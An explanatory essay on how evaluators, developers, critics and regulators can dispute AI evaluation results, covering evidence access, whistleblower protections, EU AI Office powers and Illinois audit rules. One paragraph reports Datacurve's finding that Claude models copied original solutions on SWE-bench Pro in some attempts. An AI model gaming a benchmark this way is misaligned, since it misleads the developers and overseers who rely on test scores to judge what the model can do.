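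Outsiders can sometimes contest a result without access to the model, as long as the work behind it is public. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three a day later, because a sign error had invalidated an argument that two of the papers depended on, and revised 14 others. A mathematician who doubts one of the remaining proofs can read it without running the model. The amount of material is still an obstacle. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that a computer had formally checked only one.

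Epoch AI has used the same idea in a benchmark of public problems that mathematicians had not solved. The problems have no secret answers that could leak or be wrong, and a computer can check each proof. Epoch AI also links to some of the transcripts. This approach works for mathematics but not for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, because a successful answer would be dangerous to publish.

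### An evaluator who thinks a system card misstates its work

Suppose an evaluator had four days with a model, found no sign of a dangerous ability, and told the developer that it did not have time to test the longest tasks. The system card then states that outside experts "found no dangerous ability". This is literally true but omits the most important limitation.

The evaluator knows what it did and what it reported to the developer, so it doesn't need to rerun anything. It should send the developer the disputed sentence, a replacement, and the passage of its own report that supports the change. Developers can make such corrections after publication, as Anthropic did with some of the numbers in its Claude 4 system card.

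If the developer refuses to correct its account of a finding, the contract may stop the evaluator from publishing its report or even explaining the disagreement. A developer may accept narrower confidentiality terms before testing starts, when it still wants the evaluator's name in the model card. The most useful terms would let the evaluator read the relevant passages before publication and publish a short correction that reveals nothing hazardous or secret.

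Whistleblower laws protect few outside evaluators. California's frontier AI law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not normally cover an outside nonprofit's staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois goes further than California. Large developers there must run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and covered employees can also call a hotline at the attorney general's office. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

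American trade-secret law offers broader protection. Any individual, including a contractor, may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator could therefore show a regulator confidential transcripts, but only if it suspected that the developer had broken a law, and a misleading summary may not be illegal. The developer might still sue for breach of contract, so the evaluator would need legal advice first.

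The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A person who breaks a confidentiality agreement by reporting a breach is not liable if they reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal it. The directive also protects people who go to the public, but generally only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It is less clear whether an American evaluator working under an American contract could rely on it.

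Under all these rules, the evidence goes mainly to an official, who must keep it confidential. Readers of the system card would learn of the dispute only if the official published something or the developer changed the card.

### A developer who thinks an evaluator is wrong

A developer can usually rerun the tested checkpoint but may still be unable to check the score. If it promised not to log the evaluator's tests, it has no transcripts and has never seen the tasks. It then has to ask the evaluator for a sample of the disputed runs, preferably from tasks the evaluator is willing to retire.

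Datacurve's claim that Claude cheated on SWE-bench Pro shows how a developer could contest a finding when the evidence is public. Datacurve reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the original solution in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. It reviewed only about 90 attempts per model, so 12% is about 11 attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 7% to 21%. The range should be somewhat wider because each model attempted the same tasks three times. A language model judged the attempts without human reviewers. Anthropic could reasonably dispute the rate, or argue that the benchmark's designers should not have left the answers in the test environment, but it could hardly dispute that the copying happened, because anyone can read the commands in the published attempts.

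A developer's criticism of a test also needs checking, because the developer may gain from it. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests, so OpenAI had a reason to want the benchmark discredited. OpenAI's audit is still believable because independent critics had already reported similar faults and anyone can inspect the public tasks. If the tasks had been private, readers would have had to weigh OpenAI's claims against Scale AI's.

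A developer with the right to approve publication can end the dispute by refusing. This doesn't show that the evaluator was wrong, and anyone who learns of the refusal will suspect the evaluator was right. The developer would make a stronger case by letting the report appear alongside the developer's reply and inviting a team independent of both sides to repeat the disputed runs.

### What regulators can demand

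The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and other information from a developer. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself, either because the documents aren't enough or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

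Outsiders have only limited ways to start an investigation. Companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain that its developer has broken the rules. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so an academic with good evidence could try to persuade the panel. The Office's staff and appointed experts must keep trade secrets confidential, and neither the complainant nor the public has a right to see the evidence.

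The Office may also struggle to find experts who have not already worked on the finding, because few people know how to test these models and many of them work for METR, AISI or Apollo.

Illinois chose private auditors over government testers. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains each deviation. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and developer may not have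 a financial interest in each other, and that payment cannot depend on the result.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The grounds for redaction include trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public or national security, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which was published before the governor signed the bill. Law firms disagree about the state's copy. Most say the developer must send the state a redacted report, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the state receives a report only on request. Anyone relying on this point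 would need to check the statute.

A critic who disputes a finding can't sue under the Illinois law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

California's position is less settled. Its legislature passed SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations, in 2026, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. Under this approach, a state recognises private bodies that check whether developers meet safety standards. AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That would help someone who distrusts an auditor, but it would not show them what the auditor saw. Anyone who wants to use either measure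 would need to check whether it became law and what the final text makes public.

The table sets out what each measure would do for someone who wants to see the evidence.

| Measure | New people who could see confidential evidence | What the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for researchers | None | Results of tests on released models |
| Whistleblower rules | Officials, and sometimes the developer's own directors | Usually nothing, though the EU protects some public disclosures |
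| EU AI Office's powers | Officials and the experts they appoint | No right to the evidence |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | A private auditor | A summary and a redacted report |
| California's SB 813 | Probably a private verification body | Depends on the final text |

None of these measures would by itself let an academic read the transcripts behind a disputed score, and neither would New York's RAISE Act.

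The legal powers also depend on a breach of duty, and a wrong score isn't necessarily one. An Illinois auditor might confirm that a developer ran every biology test it had promised without asking whether the tests were any good. A critic who wants a regulator to act should therefore say which duty the developer has failed to meet. A regulator can do more with a complaint that the developer promised to test the version it released but relied on results from an earlier checkpoint than with the scientific objection that the published score is too low.
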